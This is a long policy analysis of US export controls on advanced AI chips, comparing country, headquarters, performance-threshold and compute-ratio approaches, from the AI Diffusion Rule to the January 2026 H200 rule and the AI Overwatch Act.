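Most goods, such as lathes, are used in the country they are shipped to, but an engineer in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Johor and use it remotely. Under BIS's 2009 advice, the engineer's location didn't matter. BIS took a similar view of software, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. An American company could let people abroad run a program on its servers as long as they couldn't download it or obtain its code, a licence key or controlled technology.

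The November 2026 rule on remote access narrows that position, but it uses the headquarters test. It covers computing above its threshold for a Moonshot engineer logging in from London, but not for a Siemens engineer logging in from Shanghai.

The same rule tightens the headquarters test for chip factories. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors are AI chips for data centres unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. According to Morrison Foerster, manufacturers now have fewer ways to rebut this presumption when an unapproved company designed the chip, depending on where that company or its ultimate parent is based. BIS wants to prevent cases like TSMC's production of millions of dies for Huawei.

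### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, was the most ambitious attempt to control chip exports by country. The rule's text, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites an intelligence assessment that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support powerful cyberattacks and assist mass surveillance. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as a compromise that would keep the largest chip clusters and the most powerful models in the United States and a few close allies while letting most ordinary sales go ahead.

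| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 others, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | Mostly unrestricted |
| Middle | About 150, including India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates | Capped |
| Bottom | Country Group D:5, which includes China and Russia, and Macau | Almost none, as before |

These tiers combined the destination and headquarters tests. A German company could buy freely, but the German subsidiary of an Indian company could not, as Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) points out. If a buyer's parent company was based in a bottom-tier country, BIS would apply a presumption of denial wherever the chips were going, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

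Each middle-tier country had a default cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H200s (790 million ÷ 15,800). A government that made security commitments to Washington could double its cap. A company could also buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

Large data-centre companies could apply for a status exempting them from the country caps. To qualify, they had to meet requirements on ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity, including the standard the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified data. A company based in a top-tier country could then build in many countries, but it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any other single country. Companies based elsewhere, except in the bottom tier, could apply for an allowance in one country at a time.

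Chips sent to these approved companies did not count against a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). An American cloud company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's default allocation. The rule therefore restricted Malaysian companies much more than the total amount of computing in the country.

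The rule also controlled model weights (a model's parameters). Without such a control, a company could train a model on chips in the United States and send the weights anywhere. The rule covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rulemaking* (2025). That threshold is about 2.6 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1, which would have been exempt anyway because Meta published its weights. Companies could not store controlled weights in arms-embargoed countries, and could send them abroad only to companies based in top-tier countries.

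### Why partners and industry objected

India and Israel complained about their place in the middle tier. The top tier also divided the European Union, since it included Germany and Spain but not Poland, Portugal or much of Eastern Europe. In *Export Controls on AI Chips*, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that opposed the rule, had counted 20 trusted countries in the proposal, including Poland and Switzerland. The published list had 18 and included neither of them.

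ITIF also complained that BIS had barely consulted industry, and doubted the caps would work. If a country could receive 25,000 chips and three American companies each applied to send 10,000, BIS would have to decide which company lost the sale. Brookings expected the approved cloud companies to become a cartel and press the government to preserve their advantages over newcomers.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and the Trump administration abandoned the rule that month. For a time it considered limits based more on quantity. Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes a reported draft that would have required advance authorisation for exports of more than 1,000 GB300s, even to the 18 allies, and would have required buyers of 200,000 or more to invest in American AI infrastructure.

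The formal rescission in November 2026 removed the worldwide licence requirement and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster. BIS can therefore still write new rules for chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to almost anywhere.

### Licences for Southeast Asia and Brazil

Instead of using three tiers, the November rule extended the existing licence requirement to suppliers sending advanced chips to five more countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion" in these countries. The commerce secretary can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

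Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States can receive chips in these countries without this licence if the supplier meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company in Johor can take delivery while a Malaysian competitor waits for BIS to decide, which gives the American company a commercial advantage. BIS would defend the exclusion on grounds of trust.

Malaysia had attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and its trade minister told operators to comply with the US chip rules (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026). Thailand promised closer scrutiny of data centres, Indonesia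 was reviewing the rules, and Singapore said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to break other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026).

Malaysia has also set a limit on its cooperation. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept a condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but not a ban on Chinese or other companies investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). He was apparently describing a condition in trade talks with Washington, separate from BIS's rule, which mainly concerns chips that enter Malaysia. But his answer suggests that Malaysia will accept restrictions on American companies more readily than on Chinese ones.

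### Five buyers under the three tests

The tests produce different results for five kinds of buyer. The table shows whether each test would cover the transaction, and the destination column is based on the countries to which exports require a licence as of December 2026.

| Buyer | Destination | Location of use | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab renting chips in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 | Yes | Only if the rule covers users as well as buyers |
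| The lab's US subsidiary, buying chips for a site in Ohio | No | Only if its engineers are in China | Yes, but export rules generally don't cover domestic sales |
| US cloud company building in Malaysia | Yes, but for the US exclusion | Only for customers in China | No |
| Gulf company with Chinese customers | Yes | Only for customers in China | Only if the rule covers users as well as buyers |
| Singapore company with a hidden Chinese owner | Yes, since November 2026 | Only if it has users in China and someone traces them | Only if someone finds the owner |

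The Chinese lab renting in Malaysia once avoided both of BIS's tests. Anyone supplying chips to its landlord may now need a licence, because the chips are going to Malaysia and because the tenant is headquartered in China. But the destination test applies even if the landlord has no Chinese tenants.

The subsidiary in Ohio is harder for BIS to reach, because the chips it buys never leave the United States. It could train a model and send the weights to Beijing. The rescission of the Diffusion Rule removed the only export category written specifically for model weights. Congress would probably have to change the law to close this gap completely.

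BIS excludes American cloud companies in Malaysia from the new destination licence requirement because they appear low-risk under the headquarters test. However, if one of them rents enough computing to Chinese companies, the remote access control applies to it as it would to any other operator. The exclusion therefore depends on American companies checking their customers.

BIS began requiring licences for much of the Gulf in 2023, and Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule restores the earlier licensing requirements. A licence lets Washington set conditions on an Emirati company's customers before the company receives any chips. But the process can be slow. According to Carnegie, the Biden administration took months to help arrange a deal between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42.

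For the Singapore company with a hidden owner, only the destination test works without knowing who the owner is. This is the best argument for the five-country list, because a buyer can lie about its owner more easily than about the country a shipment is going to. BIS must still find the owner when it reviews the application, or discover afterwards that the chips have moved. A licence application for Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary would have listed an address in Indonesia, but Ang reports that Indonesian officials who inspected the site found unused server racks with no chips in them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

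### The case against country tests

Critics first argue that country tests catch harmless users and miss dangerous ones. ITIF calls the Diffusion Rule's caps a "highly blunt instrument" because the vast majority of buyers would use the chips lawfully. Brookings adds that the same chips are used for work unrelated to AI, such as analysing large data sets, generating graphics and solving optimisation problems. A destination test may catch many users unnecessarily, since Garcia Herrero's figures imply that at least 37% of working data-centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has no link to China. Some of that capacity belongs to American companies and is exempt, but the rest needs licences too.

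ITIF would prefer that the US control particular users and uses, along with the few clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. It estimates that these clusters have 100,000 to 400,000 chips, which makes some of them large enough for satellites to detect. Most buyers would then face no restrictions, but China could train a model the size of Llama 3.1 with far fewer chips.

Carnegie argues that controls on new countries mostly move smuggling elsewhere. BIS restricted chip exports to Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly because chips were being diverted to China, and smuggling has since appeared in Southeast Asia. In May 2025 Carnegie predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smugglers towards India, other parts of Asia or Latin America. BIS listed Brazil eighteen months later. It has not listed India, although C4ADS traced shipments of restricted chips through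 the country.

The sequence fits Carnegie's argument but does not prove it, since Southeast Asia's data-centre boom would have attracted smugglers anyway. Moving to another country also makes smuggling harder, because smugglers need new shell companies and freight agents, and an order for 5,000 Blackwell chips looks more suspicious in a country with few data centres than in Malaysia.

Brookings and ITIF warn that country-based limits will offend partners and push them to other suppliers. Brookings says Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates could find other sources of computing power, possibly with China's help. ITIF expects many countries to choose China if Washington forces them to choose, since only the United States is threatening to cut them off.

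For now, China has few chips to offer. A country that wanted another 50,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the default cap, would need almost 6% of the output that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026, and Huawei already can't meet demand at home. The warning will become more serious if Chinese production grows, because countries may still resent the controls by then.

A country test also gives data centres no reward for good security. Two Malaysian operators ordering the same chips need the same licence, even if one has armed guards and audited software and the other has neither. BIS can consider security when it reviews their applications, but neither operator can earn an exemption like the one American companies get. The Diffusion Rule rewarded security somewhat by letting approved companies install more chips. But even a company that met every security requirement could not put more than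 7% of its AI computing power in any one middle-tier country, a limit that Carnegie thinks would have added little protection.

Chinese officials complain instead that the United States wants to hold back their country's development in general. They can point to statements by American officials. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that there was "no way" the United States would let China catch up in AI and chips, according to CSIS.

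BIS gives narrower reasons in the November rule, such as weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation. It also exempts recommender systems, so it can distinguish at least one harmless use. But above the threshold, a Chinese hospital group that rents chips to study scans faces the same test as a weapons laboratory. If Beijing believes no change in its conduct would lift the controls, it has less reason to offer concessions on any particular risk.

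### Why nationality can still be useful

Defenders reply that the Chinese state can compel Chinese companies to help it, whatever their managers intend. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. A hospital group with no interest in weapons would still find it hard to refuse an official who wanted to use its chips. The law is not evidence of how often this happens, but an exporter has to consider what a buyer might do later as well as what it does now.

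For the same reason, civilian and military users are difficult to separate. If BIS approved civilian buyers one at a time, it would have to identify every company willing to buy for the Chinese military, including the 374 that Costello found and others that do not exist yet.

Nationality is also easier to check than intent. A compliance officer can usually find a company's registered address and declared owners in an afternoon. Finding out what the company will run on 5,000 chips over the next four years is much harder, and the company itself may not know. The headquarters test loses some of this advantage when owners are hidden, but hidden owners would complicate a test of intent too.

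Finally, diversion tends to cluster by country. Suppose one order in 20 is diverted in some countries and one in 500 elsewhere. If BIS has the staff to examine 1,000 orders, those orders would include about 50 diverted ones if they all came from the first group, and two if they all came from the second. Most of the large American prosecutions involve Southeast Asia, so a country list is a reasonable way to use a small staff, at least until smugglers adjust to it.

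These replies support different tests. The Chinese state's power over its companies is a reason to consider where a company is headquartered, since that power extends to the company's chips in Johor as well as in Shanghai. Clustering is a reason to consider where chips are sent, but it gives no grounds for treating a Chinese-owned company in France differently from its neighbours.

CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* gives another reason to care about location. Cloud companies build where power is cheap and governments offer incentives, and CSIS worries that some of these places are not reliably aligned with Washington and are hard to protect from Beijing's influence. A headquarters test would let an American company put any number of chips in such a place, as the November rule's US exclusion does.

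### Allies whose laws name no target

Allied governments generally cannot copy American country-based rules. Most base their export laws on international agreements, above all the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agree on lists of weapons and goods with civilian and military uses. Its founding document says that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Adding an item requires every member's consent, including Russia's, and CSIS says the process can take up to three years even under favorable circumstances.

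Allies can still add items on their own. Article 9 of the European Union's export regulation lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands cited Article 9 in June 2023 when it required licences for chipmaking machines. That same year, Japan used a 1949 law to control 23 types of equipment. Neither government had to name China, because each could require licences to export the equipment and then refuse applications for exports to China.

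Reviewing sales to friendly customers as well as Chinese ones works well enough for a few large machines from a few known companies, but it is less suited to chips that thousands of buyers want. CSIS also finds that no ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, or controls on advanced chips that apply to all of China, though Taiwan is a partial exception. The EU has no version of the Entity List, and Japan's list covers only buyers linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. China's laws, by contrast, let Beijing target a particular country and claim authority over goods abroad.

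Allies therefore find it easier to adopt a rule about what a machine can do than one about who is buying it. But CSIS doesn't think legal authority explains the whole difference, since the Dutch and Japanese controls show that governments can act when they want to. Some governments lack the staff to enforce more controls or don't want to lose sales in China. The MATCH Act's threat to use American jurisdiction after 150 days puts pressure on reluctant governments, but gives them little time to change their laws.

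### Carnegie's reformed tiers

Carnegie accepts many of these criticisms of the Diffusion Rule and still favors tiers. It regards licences for a few smuggling hotspots, roughly what BIS adopted in November 2026, as a reasonable short-term response that would lead to repeated rounds of new controls. A permanent middle tier would avoid that, because smugglers who left Malaysia would find limits in the next country too. Carnegie proposed several changes:

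- The top tier would include the whole EU, Israel, Switzerland and Iceland.
- Washington would tell middle-tier governments that they could move up as part of a deal.
- India and other major partners would get higher caps.
- The 7% limit would go, though American cloud companies would still have to keep most of their computing power at home.
- The licence-free allowance would fall from about 1,700 H100-equivalents per company per year to about 300.

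The lower allowance is meant to stop smugglers from using shell companies. With an allowance of 1,700 chips each, ten shell companies could buy 17,000 H100s in a year, slightly more than the 16,000 H200s that could train Llama 3.1 in ten weeks. Smugglers would need 57 companies to buy that many if the allowance were 300. But Carnegie would also double the allowance every year for three years to keep up with better chips. It would then be 2,400, more than the 1,700 Carnegie considers too high.

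Carnegie thinks the alternatives are worse. Keeping almost all chips in the United States would leave American companies without enough electricity or foreign customers, and might lead Japan and the Netherlands to stop cooperating on chipmaking equipment. Controlling only the worst destinations would let smuggling continue elsewhere. Negotiating a separate deal with every country would require dozens of agreements and thousands of licensing decisions, and Carnegie doubts the State and Commerce departments could manage them.

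A tier system also needs a lot of staff, since someone must count chips against about 150 caps. By itself, it would do little about rentals. Moonshot has sought computing power from European cloud companies, and Carnegie's larger top tier would make it easier for those companies to buy chips. Regulators would still need the headquarters test to stop them from renting chips to Moonshot.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers

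Anthropic adopted a headquarters test of its own in September 2025. It already refused to serve customers in China and some other countries, but Chinese companies could use its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. The new policy bars any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries. Anthropic argued that such companies could face legal demands to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could distill its models to improve their own.

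An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the policy would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Its annualized revenue was then about $5 billion, so the loss was probably a few percent. That is a substantial sacrifice for a private company, although Anthropic also had a commercial reason to keep competitors from copying its models.

The policy covers some cases that export rules miss. The Chinese lab's subsidiary in Ohio can buy chips without an export licence, but not access to Anthropic's models. The 50% threshold also covers joint ventures. If two Chinese companies each hold 30% of a business in Singapore, Anthropic would count it as 60% Chinese-owned, even if neither company qualifies as its ultimate parent.

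Customers can hide their ownership from Anthropic, as they can from BIS. If the White House is right that Moonshot secretly distilled Fable, the ownership rule forced Moonshot to disguise itself but did not keep it out. Opening a new account is far easier than moving a data centre, so ownership checks are probably even easier to evade for AI models than for chips.

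## Controls based on chip performance and total computing power

An ownership rule fails when a buyer lies about its owners. A performance limit avoids this problem because a laboratory can measure a chip's performance, which is the same whoever buys it. The US government can keep the limit constant, tie it to the performance of American or Chinese chips, or cap the total computing power sold.

| Design | Rule | Purpose | Main weakness |
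|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | No chip above a set performance | Keep a certain level of technology out of reach | Technology overtakes it, and manufacturers design chips to fall just below it |
| Threshold behind the US frontier | No chip less than, say, 18 months behind America's best | Keep selling while staying ahead | The permitted chips improve even if China's don't |
| Threshold pegged to China | No chip better than the best that China makes in quantity | Compete with Huawei without giving China better chips | It doesn't limit how many chips China buys |
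| Cap on quantity or on the compute ratio | No sales that would give China too much computing power in total | Protect the overall American lead | A ratio requires a count of China's chips, which nobody has |

### The computer controls of the 1990s

The United States has used fixed thresholds before. In the 1990s it rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. According to *Export Controls*, a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, a January 1996 policy sorted countries into four tiers and removed licence requirements for most exports of computers rated up to 2,000 MTOPS. Civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries, which included China, India and Russia, could get faster computers than those countries' armed forces could.

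Ordinary computers soon approached the export limits. In 1999 a desktop with Intel's Pentium III chip reached about 1,300 MTOPS, and Intel expected to release chips capable of more than 5,000 the next year, according to the Arms Control Association. An office server with two of those newer chips could have exceeded the limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers in tier 3. The Clinton administration delayed raising that limit for months to avoid partisan attacks, then raised it to 12,300. More increases followed.

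| Announced | New limit for tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 12,300 (civilian buyers only) |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit for civilian buyers therefore rose 27-fold in about two and a half years. In August 1999 the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as BIS was then called, also moved Brazil, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland to the top tier.

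The government justified these increases mostly by pointing to the computers already on sale. In the Federal Register (2000), it called 28,000 MTOPS "a realistic and enforceable control level" because computers of that speed were widely available. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) noted that the case for 190,000 MTOPS also focused on availability, and asked for a more thorough analysis. A limit based on availability reflects what officials think they can enforce and doesn't account for what a buyer could do with a faster computer.

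The speed thresholds quickly went out of date. Exporters had to notify the government before selling tier 3 countries a computer above a certain speed, and Congress required a waiting period before any change to that threshold. A threshold of 28,000 MTOPS took effect on 26 February 2001. By then the administration had already announced its replacement, 85,000 MTOPS, which took effect 22 days later, on 20 March, according to the *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002).

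Buyers could also combine slower computers. GAO concluded in another report titled *Export Controls* that this made limits on individual machines ineffective. At the time, computers above 28,000 MTOPS required a licence, but people had built clusters of up to 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled computers.

AI chips are easier to control in one respect, because a handful of companies make them and sell most of them to large customers, whereas hundreds of thousands of small businesses were expected to buy computers with several Pentium-class chips. Washington has therefore been able to tighten its AI chip limits while the technology improved. But clusters are a bigger problem with AI chips, because developers already train large AI models on thousands of connected chips.

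### How Nvidia designed around the thresholds

Nvidia avoided the October 2022 rule by slowing the connections on its chips. The rule covered chips with both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The A100 met both thresholds, with a TPP of 4,992 and a speed of exactly 600, so Nvidia cut the speed to 400 for the A800 and left the processing power unchanged. The H800, an H100 with slower connections, also fell outside the rule, although its TPP was more than three times the threshold.

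In October 2023, BIS replaced the connection test with one for performance density, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Officials may have worried that Chinese companies would train large models on larger numbers of weaker chips, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The density test also makes it harder to evade the rule by splitting a powerful design into smaller chips.

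Under the new rule, a data-centre chip with a TPP below 4,800 needed a licence if it had either of these combinations:

- a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2

Nvidia's H20 avoided both. Its TPP is 2,368, and its area of about 814 square millimetres gives it a density of 2.9. The rule also affected Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card with a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

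The H20 also showed why a single number is not enough to describe a chip's performance. Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters and each parameter takes up one byte. To generate a token for one user, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory. The H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most 57 tokens per second (4,000 ÷ 70), while the H100 reads 3,350 and can generate at most 48. During training, the chip uses each parameter for many tokens at once, so arithmetic speed matters more, and the H100 can be almost seven times as fast.

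A commercial service processes many users' requests together, so each memory read serves several users and the H20's advantage shrinks. Triolo recounts that American officials still came to see the H20 as ideal for running models, just as that work was becoming more important. In April 2025 they required licences to export it to China.

Manufacturers can redesign their chips in response to each new test. Triolo complains that Nvidia twice had to redesign its chips at great cost, only for Washington to restrict the new ones. Supporters of tighter controls can reply that Nvidia chose to build products just below each limit.

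### What the January 2026 rule requires

The rule that made H200 sales possible combines a fixed threshold with a cap on quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Other advanced chips still face a presumption of denial.

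| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples of chips within its limits. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, which suggests that BIS chose which chips to allow and then set the limits to fit them.

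Meeting the technical limits only makes an application eligible for review. The exporter must also certify several things:

- **Quantity.** Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than 50% of the amount shipped to customers in the United States for use there, measured in TPP.
- **American supply.** The exports won't delay any American order for the exporter's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips of a similar or more advanced kind for American users.
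- **Testing.** An independent laboratory based in the United States will check every shipment there before it leaves. It can test a sample of its own choosing.
- **Customers.** The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use. The buyer must have physical security and screen remote users, and the exporter must give BIS a list of any remote users in China and seven other places.

The 50% cap applies to each chip separately and counts every unit shipped in the United States since the chip went on sale. H200s that American companies bought in 2024 therefore still add to China's allowance. The cap largely ends the practice of designing chips for China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero. BIS also says a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the agency published the rule.

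The cap limits China's supply of H200s to half of America's, but it does not guarantee any particular lead in total computing power. Each additional eligible chip model has its own allowance. American companies can also buy Blackwells, which would widen their lead without affecting the H200 cap.

CNAS (2026) calculated that the cap would let China buy almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, less than half of Phillips-Robins and Tan's upper figure of 2 million. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the cap at 890,000 chips and estimated that they would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That implies a baseline of only about 350,000 H200s, which is probably one year's supply, because ChinaTalk estimates that China already has the equivalent of 1.8 million. Adding 890,000 H200s would increase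 that total by about 50%.

The requirement to put American buyers first resembles the GAIN AI Act, which Congress dropped from the previous year's defence bill. The act would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China or other embargoed countries. BIS adopted part of the idea by regulation, but under its rule the exporter certifies that American buyers will not lose out, and BIS can change the requirement without congressional approval.

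If officials interpret this requirement strictly, it could block most exports during a shortage, when H200s compete with Blackwells for factory capacity. Nvidia could comply more easily if it sold existing stock or if TSMC had spare capacity.

Under the rule, case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. An application to send H200s to a Beijing company's site in Johor still faces a presumption of denial, as does one to send them to Russia.

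### Following America's best chip or China's

Triolo wants thresholds that change as technology improves. He objects that the 2022 rules defined "advanced" processor factories as those making 16- or 14-nanometre chips, when leading factories were already producing 7- and 5-nanometre chips. He would define the cutting edge of chip design as Nvidia's Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell, or Feynman, which is due in 2028. The government would update the thresholds regularly with advice from a panel of industry experts.

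Triolo's proposal would let American companies keep selling in China and would give enforcement officials less to police. Officials would stop spending resources on the smuggling of older chips such as the A100 and H200. The proposal would also give chip companies a say in rules that limit their own sales, so the government would need independent experts as well.

Phillips-Robins and Tan cite reports that the Trump administration plans to sell chips "about 18 months behind the state of the art", but the 18 months could be counted from different dates. If they start when Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in large numbers, around the end of 2024, China could have bought those chips from mid-2026. If they start when Rubin replaces Blackwell in late 2026, China must wait until mid-2028.

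On either reading, the chips China could buy would improve as fast as American chips do. Blackwell's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, more than twice the H200's. Moving the limit up one generation would let China buy the B200 even if Huawei had made no progress.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would therefore tie the limit to China's latest widely available chip. American companies could compete with Huawei, but Chinese developers would not automatically get better hardware whenever Nvidia improved its products. They would count only chips that China can make in commercial quantities, so that it could not raise the limit with a prototype.

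A limit pegged to Huawei's 910C would be much stricter than current policy. It would cap TPP at about 12,000 and memory bandwidth at 3,200 gigabytes per second. The H200 would exceed both limits, since it has 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C, and the H20 would exceed the bandwidth limit. Nvidia would therefore have to design yet another chip for China. But the January rule's quantity cap allows no exports of a chip sold only in China, so Washington would have to change the cap before using this peg.

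Officials would also have to decide which Chinese chip to peg the limit to. Huawei's newer 950PR has only half the 910C's memory bandwidth, so a limit pegged to the latest chip could be stricter than one pegged to the best chip. If Huawei makes its 960 in large numbers in 2027, the limit would rise to roughly the H200's level.

Pegging the limit to China's best chip would not by itself preserve the American lead in compute. Huawei can't meet demand, so importing another million chips of the same quality would greatly increase China's computing power. Triolo's proposal has the same problem because, as he points out, Chinese companies can get "good enough" results with larger numbers of weaker chips.

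### Capping the compute ratio

Phillips-Robins and Tan would add a limit on the ratio between American and Chinese compute. They suggest 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio, which would leave room for some sales. The number of chips China could buy would be:

Permitted sales = US compute ÷ target ratio − Chinese compute

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose the United States has 10 million units of compute and China has 1 million, a ratio of 10 to 1. Selling China 250,000 units would lower the ratio to 8 to 1 (10 ÷ 1.25), and selling 2 million would lower it to 3.3 to 1 (10 ÷ 3). If American customers would otherwise have bought the same chips, the ratios would fall further, to 7.8 to 1 (9.75 ÷ 1.25) and 2.7 to 1 (8 ÷ 3).

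Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, proposed a stricter minimum. He would allow sales only while the United States had at least 10 times as much AI data-centre compute as China, and US intelligence agencies would estimate the ratio every year.

Moolenaar's rule would also need a quantity limit. If the agencies reported a ratio of 10.1 to 1 and Washington then approved every order for a year, China could buy millions of chips before the next estimate. To prevent this, officials would have to calculate what the ratio would be after each sale. In the illustration, China could buy nothing at first. If the US total grew to 15 million units and China's own production brought its total to 1.3 million, China could then buy 200,000.

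A ratio cap depends heavily on the estimate of China's stock. Permitted sales are the small difference between the stock the cap allows China and the stock it already has, so a modest error in either number can change them a lot. The table keeps the American stock at 10 million and shows what happens if Washington believes China has 1 million units and allows sales of another 250,000 to reach a ratio of 8 to 1.

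| China's true stock | Sales that 8 to 1 should allow | Actual ratio after selling 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 450,000 | 9.5 to 1 |
| 1 million | 250,000 | 8 to 1 |
| 1.2 million | 50,000 | 6.9 to 1 |
| 1.5 million | None | 5.7 to 1 |

If Washington underestimates China's stock by 200,000 units, it will allow the sale of five times as many chips as it should. The uncertainty in real estimates is much larger than 200,000 units. ChinaTalk's 90% range for the compute that Chinese companies can use is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

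The effect of a ratio cap depends as much on how it defines each country's chips as on how accurately they are counted. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and every chip outside Chinese hands counts as American. If China's total includes the chips it rents abroad, it has 2.8 million, and an 8-to-1 cap allows no sales. If rented chips count as American, China has about 1.8 million and could buy roughly 475,000 more (18.2 million ÷ 8 − 1.8 million). If the United States instead gets credit only for the 70% of the world's compute that it has, the cap again allows no sales. A law that set a ratio without defining whose chips count would leave the most important decision to the officials who count them.

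Phillips-Robins and Tan acknowledge many of these difficulties. They doubt that spy agencies are well suited to this kind of commercial intelligence, and they warn that an annual estimate would let one mistake affect a year's worth of orders. The consequences would last even longer because the chips keep working for years. They advise a cautious ratio if Washington worries more about helping China too much than about losing sales.

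The cap would give Nvidia more reason to stop diversion, because every smuggled chip that officials know about would reduce the number Nvidia could sell legally. But Nvidia would also have a reason to argue that estimates of smuggling were too high, and Beijing would have a reason to hide its chips.

With both a peg and a cap in place, American companies could sell better chips as Huawei's chips improved, but fewer of them as Huawei's production grew. The shrinking sales would become a problem for those who want to keep China dependent on American technology, because Nvidia would lose access to the market just as Huawei became a serious competitor.

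### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress has taken a simpler approach to Blackwell chips. In December 2025, after Trump approved the H200, Representative Brian Mast introduced a bill that would subject sales of chips at least as capable as the H20 to the kind of congressional oversight used for arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025). Senator Jim Banks introduced a Senate version in April 2026 and got it into the Senate's defence bill in July (WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026)).

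The April text, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), divided chips into two groups. BIS would have to refuse every licence to send the more powerful group to China and other listed countries, or to companies headquartered there. That group included:

- chips with a TPP of at least 21,000
- chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 21
- chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that met one of the October 2023 combinations of TPP and density, or had a TPP of at least 4,800

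The density test would stop Nvidia from selling half a Blackwell. Such a chip would have a TPP of about 18,000, below the main limit, but its density of roughly 22 would be too high. The H200 would avoid the ban because its density is about 19. The test for newly marketed chips would prevent most other redesigns.

BIS could still grant licences for less powerful chips, such as the H200. It would first have to notify two congressional committees, usually 30 days in advance, and certify that the sale would not support China's military or harm the American lead in total installed processing power. The bill set no particular ratio for that lead. It also covered chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, which would include the H20 despite its low TPP.

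The April text would have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the administration gave Congress a national AI strategy. BIS could not have changed the technical limits until two years after that, which might have repeated the delays of the 1990s. The bill also exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres. This exemption could cover workstation cards such as the RTX PRO 5500, which Chinese companies have rushed to order.

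The version in the December defence bill would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips for "at least 18 months", according to The Business Times. The April text had no such time limit. If the president signed the bill in late December, the ban would last until at least late June 2028.

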